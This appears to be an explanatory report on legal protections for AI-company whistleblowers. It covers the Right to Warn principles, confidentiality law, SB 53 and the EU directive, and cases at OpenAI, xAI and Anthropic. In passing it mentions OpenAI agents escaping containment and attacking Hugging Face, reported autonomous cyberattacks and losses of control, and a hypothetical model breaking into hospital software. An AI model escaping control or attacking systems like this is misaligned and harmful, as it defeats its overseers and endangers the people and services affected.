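On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

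1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

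The last principle caused most of the argument. Achiam thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. That overstates the principle, because the signatories agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. But they did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed.

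A deadline would help, because it is much easier to judge whether a company missed a deadline than whether its process failed in some general way. In an example Saunders gives, a company promises to answer within 30 days, and an employee who hears nothing by then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. A company could still meet the deadline with a meaningless reply.

Since 2024, OpenAI has dropped the threat to equity. California now requires anonymous channels, but they lead to the company itself rather than to an independent body, as the signatories wanted. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service closer to what they proposed, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. No American law protects AI workers in the way the fourth principle proposes.

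Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract forbids it. Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic after four months, told Curi in September 2026 that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so the company took nothing he had earned. He still held equity in OpenAI, a rival. Someone who stays long enough to own a large stake has a financial reason not to say things that could reduce its value.

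### Legal limits on confidentiality agreements

The OpenAI complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, unless the agreement covers certain information from a lawyer's work for a client.

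The SEC can act against a contract's wording alone. In 2015 it penalized the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, and KBR agreed to correct it and contact the staff who had signed. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements with its clients. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the SEC's rule "outrageously broad" because it applies to anyone, not just employers. This breadth helps AI workers because the rule covered OpenAI even as a private company. But it covers only securities violations, so an employee who wants to warn a health agency about a model that could help make a pathogen cannot rely on it.

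The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers more kinds of violation. It protects people who report suspected lawbreaking in confidence to an official or a lawyer from claims under federal and state trade secret law (U.S. Code, 2021). The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal, according to the text on GovInfo, a government publishing site. A worker who sues over retaliation may also show the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they keep it out of the public record. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information. The complainants' lawyers argued that OpenAI's agreements might violate this law too, according to Whistleblower Network News.

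The immunity doesn't cover dangers that break no law, and it has two other gaps. It applies only to trade secret claims, so a company might still sue for breach of contract, although a court could well refuse to enforce a contract that hides lawbreaking. It also doesn't protect the worker's job. Section 1102.5 makes an exception for trade secrets, so an engineer who gave one to a state agency could be safe from a trade secret lawsuit and still get fired.

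Some laws forbid gag clauses directly. Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, bars a frontier developer from adopting or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Section 1102.5 similarly bars employers from preventing reports of violations, and several bills in Congress would stop contracts from waiving the rights those bills create. Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower rights always override confidentiality agreements.

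These bans would not have solved the whole problem at OpenAI, because they only cover reports to authorities and managers. A company could probably still forbid a former researcher from criticizing its lawful but dangerous conduct in a newspaper. Lifting a gag clause also does not make it wise to hand over every technical detail. In California, the public cannot obtain employees' reports through records requests, CalMatters notes, which reduces the risk that such details become public.

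Different rules apply to classified information, which some AI companies handle in their work for governments. A person who discloses it to someone without clearance can go to prison, however good their reasons, so they need a cleared recipient, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. A company cannot make its own records classified by calling them secret. However, American law treats most information about designing nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment it exists, so an employee whose model produces such a design should assume it is restricted.

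### When a worker can go to the press

Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects some workers who go public. They must usually report to an authority first, with or without telling the company, and may go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

Workers can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. They can also skip it if an official report would expose them to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence. A worker who meets these conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets, provided that they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure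 was necessary to reveal the breach. The protection would therefore not cover unnecessary technical details.

Three months is a long time in frontier AI. If the directive had covered OpenAI's staff in 2026 and someone had reported the agents' escape to an authority on 29 May, the deadline would have fallen on 29 August, seven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The emergency exception might have applied sooner, but few people in May could have been sure there was an emergency.

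In the United States, a private-sector worker who goes to the press usually has no whistleblower protection. In 2011, a federal appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper. The First Amendment does not help much either, because it restrains the government, not private employers.

Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosures about grave dangers or persistently unaddressed wrongdoing, but they call this "unprecedented in the US" and do not recommend it there. "Unprecedented" is slightly too strong, because federal employees sometimes have such protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

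Their caution is understandable, because a bill that protected leaks to the press would face much more opposition. But that caution leaves an AI worker with no protected option if the authorities ignore a serious warning. Congress could copy the EU's conditions and exclude weights, working attack methods and personal data from the protection. The exclusions would matter more than the conditions, because a worker who wrongly thinks there is an emergency does limited damage by describing it in general terms but a great deal by publishing code.

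### One report and three recipients

Suppose a risk analyst at a large frontier developer in California has a 40-page internal report. It describes tests in which a new model broke into a patient-records program that many hospitals use. The company's published framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can do this, but the company released the model last week without them. One appendix contains working code for the attack, and another names 12 hospitals that are trying out the model.

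| Part of the report | State attorney general | Member of Congress | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and missing safeguards | Full findings, with dates | Short summary | General conclusion only, and without legal protection |
| Name of the flawed program | Include, so that officials can warn its maker | Leave out at first | Remove, at least until the maker has fixed it |
| Attack code | Say that it exists and where the company keeps it | Remove | Remove |
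| Hospitals' names | Leave out unless they need a warning | Remove | Remove |
| Training methods | Leave out unless needed to explain the danger | Remove | Remove |

The attorney general is the safest recipient. The analyst is reporting a suspected violation of SB 53 in confidence to a state official, so both the whistleblower statutes and the trade secret immunity should apply. Giving the document's title, date and location may be better than sending a copy, because the attorney general can demand the original from the company, and the company has less reason to accuse the analyst of taking its property.

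The analyst is less certain to be protected when writing to a member of Congress, because California's statutes may not cover the letter and Sarbanes-Oxley might not apply. The trade secret immunity presumably covers disclosures to members of Congress, since they are federal officials, but few of their offices can store attack code securely. A two-page summary is enough for a committee to decide whether to ask the company for the rest.

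The analyst would take less legal risk by discussing only public documents with a journalist. They could point out, for example, that the company's description of the model never mentions safeguards promised in the framework. This might still breach a non-disparagement clause, but it would reveal no secrets. Confirming the test results would break the confidentiality agreement. If the analyst did so anyway, they should leave out the program's name as well as the code, because attackers could use the name to work out where to look. They should also remove colleagues' names and the testers' prompts.

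A disclosure can also leave out too much. An official who learns only that "a model is dangerous" cannot investigate, and a careful journalist will not publish a claim nobody can check. The journalist might find a second source, or ask the company about the missing safeguards without seeing the report. The attack code should go to the maker of the patient-records program, which needs it to fix the flaw. The analyst can urge the company to send it, and the attorney general can make sure that someone does.

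## What happened to staff who raised alarms

The best-known people to raise alarms at frontier developers did so before SB 53 took effect, or in ways that no American whistleblower law protects. OpenAI dismissed two of them and xAI dismissed one. No court appears to have ruled on any of these dismissals. Two researchers resigned from Anthropic, and more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government for help.

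### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, believed the company could not stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or its most valuable research. He wrote an internal memo about this and showed it to a few colleagues and leaders. After a security breach a few weeks later, he sent it to some board members.

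The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal staff forum, but did not reach the systems that held the models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the FBI. They also did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. SB 53 would probably not require a report of the same breach today, since the hacker never reached the weights and nobody was hurt.

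In a June 2024 podcast interview, Aschenbrenner said that he received a formal warning for sending the memo to the board and that OpenAI fired him several months later, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Woo and Palazzolo, of the news site The Information, reported at the time of the firing that the company had dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information.

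The alleged leak was a different document, about safety and security measures for advanced AI. Aschenbrenner told the podcast he had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback (NDTV quotes the passage). OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that the company had already published a similar timetable and that sharing documents this way was normal there.

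The main dispute is whether the memo led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He says OpenAI told him it was the reason he was fired rather than given another warning. An OpenAI spokesperson said that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". Company politics could also have played a part. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return after the board removed Altman in 2023, and he says a lawyer asked whether he was loyal to the company.

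### Devin Kim's complaints at xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. The *Complaint* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that Kim worried xAI's chatbot, Grok, could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons, and that he later found it treated some racial groups worse than others.

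From December 2024, Kim raised safety problems with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and with his own supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba. He moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. In August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination, and on 12 September he gave Elon Musk an update on the project.

Three days later, Ba fired Kim, who had planned to demonstrate his findings to the company's leaders that week. Ba said that the project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected to the dismissal. Hendrycks told Kim that night that Ba had kept changing the reason for it. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that neither company immediately commented on the lawsuit.

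Even if Kim proves all of this, he could still lose on the law. His main claim, under section 1102.5, requires that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation. He cites a federal law against giving weapons instructions to people who intend violence, and a California provision that nobody "should" face discrimination in the design or use of AI. xAI could argue that Grok's ability to give such instructions broke no law, and that the California provision only states a policy. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary, suggests that a ruling for Kim could reinforce protection for employees who raise safety concerns internally.

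The complaint's most specific accusation of lawbreaking is that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. But the complaint does not claim that Kim reported this, and section 1102.5 would not have protected a report that concerned only European law.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy. According to TechSpot, she opposed "adult mode", a ChatGPT feature for mature conversations that Altman announced in October 2025. She also raised concerns about child safety, apparently inside the company.

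OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

The known facts don't show whether the fired safety executive discriminated against a colleague, or whether her objections to "adult mode" contributed to her dismissal, though Landymore calls the episode "shady" in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI's silence about the details proves little, because it could hardly publish its evidence without exposing the colleague.

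### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025, announced his resignation in a letter on X in February 2026. His work at Anthropic included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

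Sharma resigned from Anthropic and was not dismissed. He wrote that he was proud of his work, and he planned to study poetry, according to BusinessGhana's *AI safety leader says world is in peril*. His account gives Anthropic little to dispute because it does not describe a particular decision or incident. An OpenAI researcher who resigned the same week complained more specifically about the company's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT.

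Jacob Coxon was much more direct when he left Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did but were racing ahead because they did not trust any rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

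Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. These statements were startling from serving staff but revealed few secrets. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher already put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

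Critics mostly disagree with Coxon's judgement about whether the race is justified and what anyone can do about it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon does not say what people should do, though he did urge other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions".

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories were concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not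 ask any company to slow down immediately. Willison later gave the number of signatories as 1,324.

Signatories had little reason to expect retaliation, because some of the bosses signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The US government was less receptive to slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September that America could not pause because China would not.

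The 2026 letter had about a hundred times as many signatories as the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which accused AI companies of silencing their staff. But the 2026 letter criticized no employer, and signing something alongside the chief executive takes much less courage. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence that staff feel free to report their own company's failures.

### Disclosure and dissent

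Coxon, Sharma and the people who signed the letter expressed dissent. They thought their company or the whole industry was going in the wrong direction, and they relied mostly on public facts. A disclosure gives the recipient new information about a particular event, test or safeguard. Aschenbrenner's memo and Kim's report on Grok were disclosures, even though both men also wanted their companies to change course. Beiermeister's objection to adult mode was dissent about a product, but a warning that a particular age check did not work would have been a disclosure.

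Whistleblower laws are written mainly for disclosures, not disagreements about strategy. An official can investigate a broken safeguard, but a judge is poorly placed to decide whether Anthropic is developing AI too quickly. A company also needs to be able to choose a strategy that some of its staff oppose.

Whether a concern counts as dissent or a protected disclosure depends partly on how the employee expresses it. A researcher who writes that "safety always loses to deadlines" is expressing dissent. If the same researcher tells California's attorney general that on 3 February a manager cancelled a bioweapons test required by the company's framework, the researcher is disclosing a suspected violation, which California protects.

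This leaves a gap, because the most serious danger may come from a strategy that breaks no rule and has not yet caused an incident. California's Labor Code gives dissenters some other protection by limiting employers' control over their workers' political activity. That might cover an employee who signs a letter to the government, but it is less likely to cover one who calls a particular product launch reckless.

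### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Employers rarely write down that they are firing someone for raising a concern. The worker usually has to infer the motive from the timing and from inconsistencies in the company's explanation.

Timing is particularly weak evidence of retaliation when the worker's job is to find problems. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, half of them raise a concern in any three-month period, and the company dismisses 5% of them a year for unrelated reasons. Of the ten people dismissed each year, on average five will have raised a concern in the previous three months, and all five dismissals could look like retaliation to an outsider. So the fact that OpenAI fired Beiermeister within weeks of her objections isn't enough to show retaliation. It would help to know whether the discrimination complaint came before her objections, who made the decision, and how the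 company had treated other people accused of the same thing. Most of that evidence is in confidential personnel files.

Kim has more support for his claim, because he alleges that Ba gave several different reasons for firing him and that Hendrycks heard some of them. xAI could reply that Kim had been complaining for nine months, during which it let him move to the safety team and present his findings to Musk. Kim says Ba acted to stop the demonstration planned for that week. He also claims that xAI fired him partly to prevent his equity from vesting. This second motive complicates his case, but under section 1102.5 his complaints only have to be a contributing factor.

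Aschenbrenner's account would be the strongest if he could prove it. If OpenAI told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of only warning him, then the memo contributed to the decision. Under California's rules, the company would then have to prove that it would have fired him for the alleged leak alone, which would contradict what it had told him. But OpenAI denies that the memo led to his departure, and without a recording or a written note, a court would have to decide whom to believe.

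Many employment contracts require private arbitration, so some disputes never reach a public court. In November 2026, a federal appeals court let eight former SpaceX employees keep their case in court. They say the company fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged posts, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. The ruling is unlikely to help AI safety staff, because it depends on a federal law about sexual harassment claims.

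### Cases the public never sees

Five individuals and one letter cannot show how often AI companies retaliate. There is usually no news story when a company thanks an employee and fixes the problem, or when an employee decides to keep quiet. Those who become known may also be better placed than most. Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay two months after his dismissal and used it as the basis for a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. A junior engineer on a work visa could have a much harder time.

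Departures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics left in August 2026, the same week as its former chief operating officer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Their exits could reflect a disagreement about safety or just a reshuffle before a stock-market listing.

The public can't count formal complaints either. SB 53 keeps covered employees' reports out of California's public records, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports, so someone may have used either route successfully without the public finding out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reports.

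None of the five individuals is publicly known to have reported a containment failure to a regulator, so the new laws have not been visibly tested on the kind of disclosure they are most needed for. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five AI companies, citing reports that several of the companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Staff presumably knew about many of these incidents before the public did. Some may have told officials in confidence, and anonymous sources told Reuters about the German wiki.

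### The same cases under today's laws

The table assumes that each case happened today at a large frontier developer in California, and that the facts were as the employee described them. Kim would benefit most from the change in the law. He worked on catastrophic risks and warned his managers about biological weapons, so SB 53 might protect him even if no law had been broken. New York's broader law might protect Beiermeister better. Aschenbrenner's memo would fit the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's clause on security lapses more easily than it fits any law now in force.

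| Case | Does the subject qualify? | Does the channel qualify? | Does the person qualify? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, if weak security broke the company's framework or created a catastrophic danger | Board: probably; outside researchers: no | Yes for violations; probably for dangers | Memo probably protected; shared document not protected |
| Kim | Probably, for biological weapons; less certain for bias | Yes, for managers | Yes | Probably protected |
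| Beiermeister | Only if she reasonably suspected a violation, such as of a child-protection law | Managers: yes; ordinary colleagues: no | Yes for violations; probably not for dangers | Uncertain |
| Sharma | No, too general | No, public letter | Probably, while employed | Not protected |
| Coxon | No, mostly about strategy | No, public posts | Possibly, while employed | Not protected |
| Hubinger and Marks | No, mostly opinion | No, public posts | Probably | Not protected |
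| Letter signatories | No, a policy request | No, public statement | Some of them | Not protected as whistleblowers; perhaps protected for political activity |
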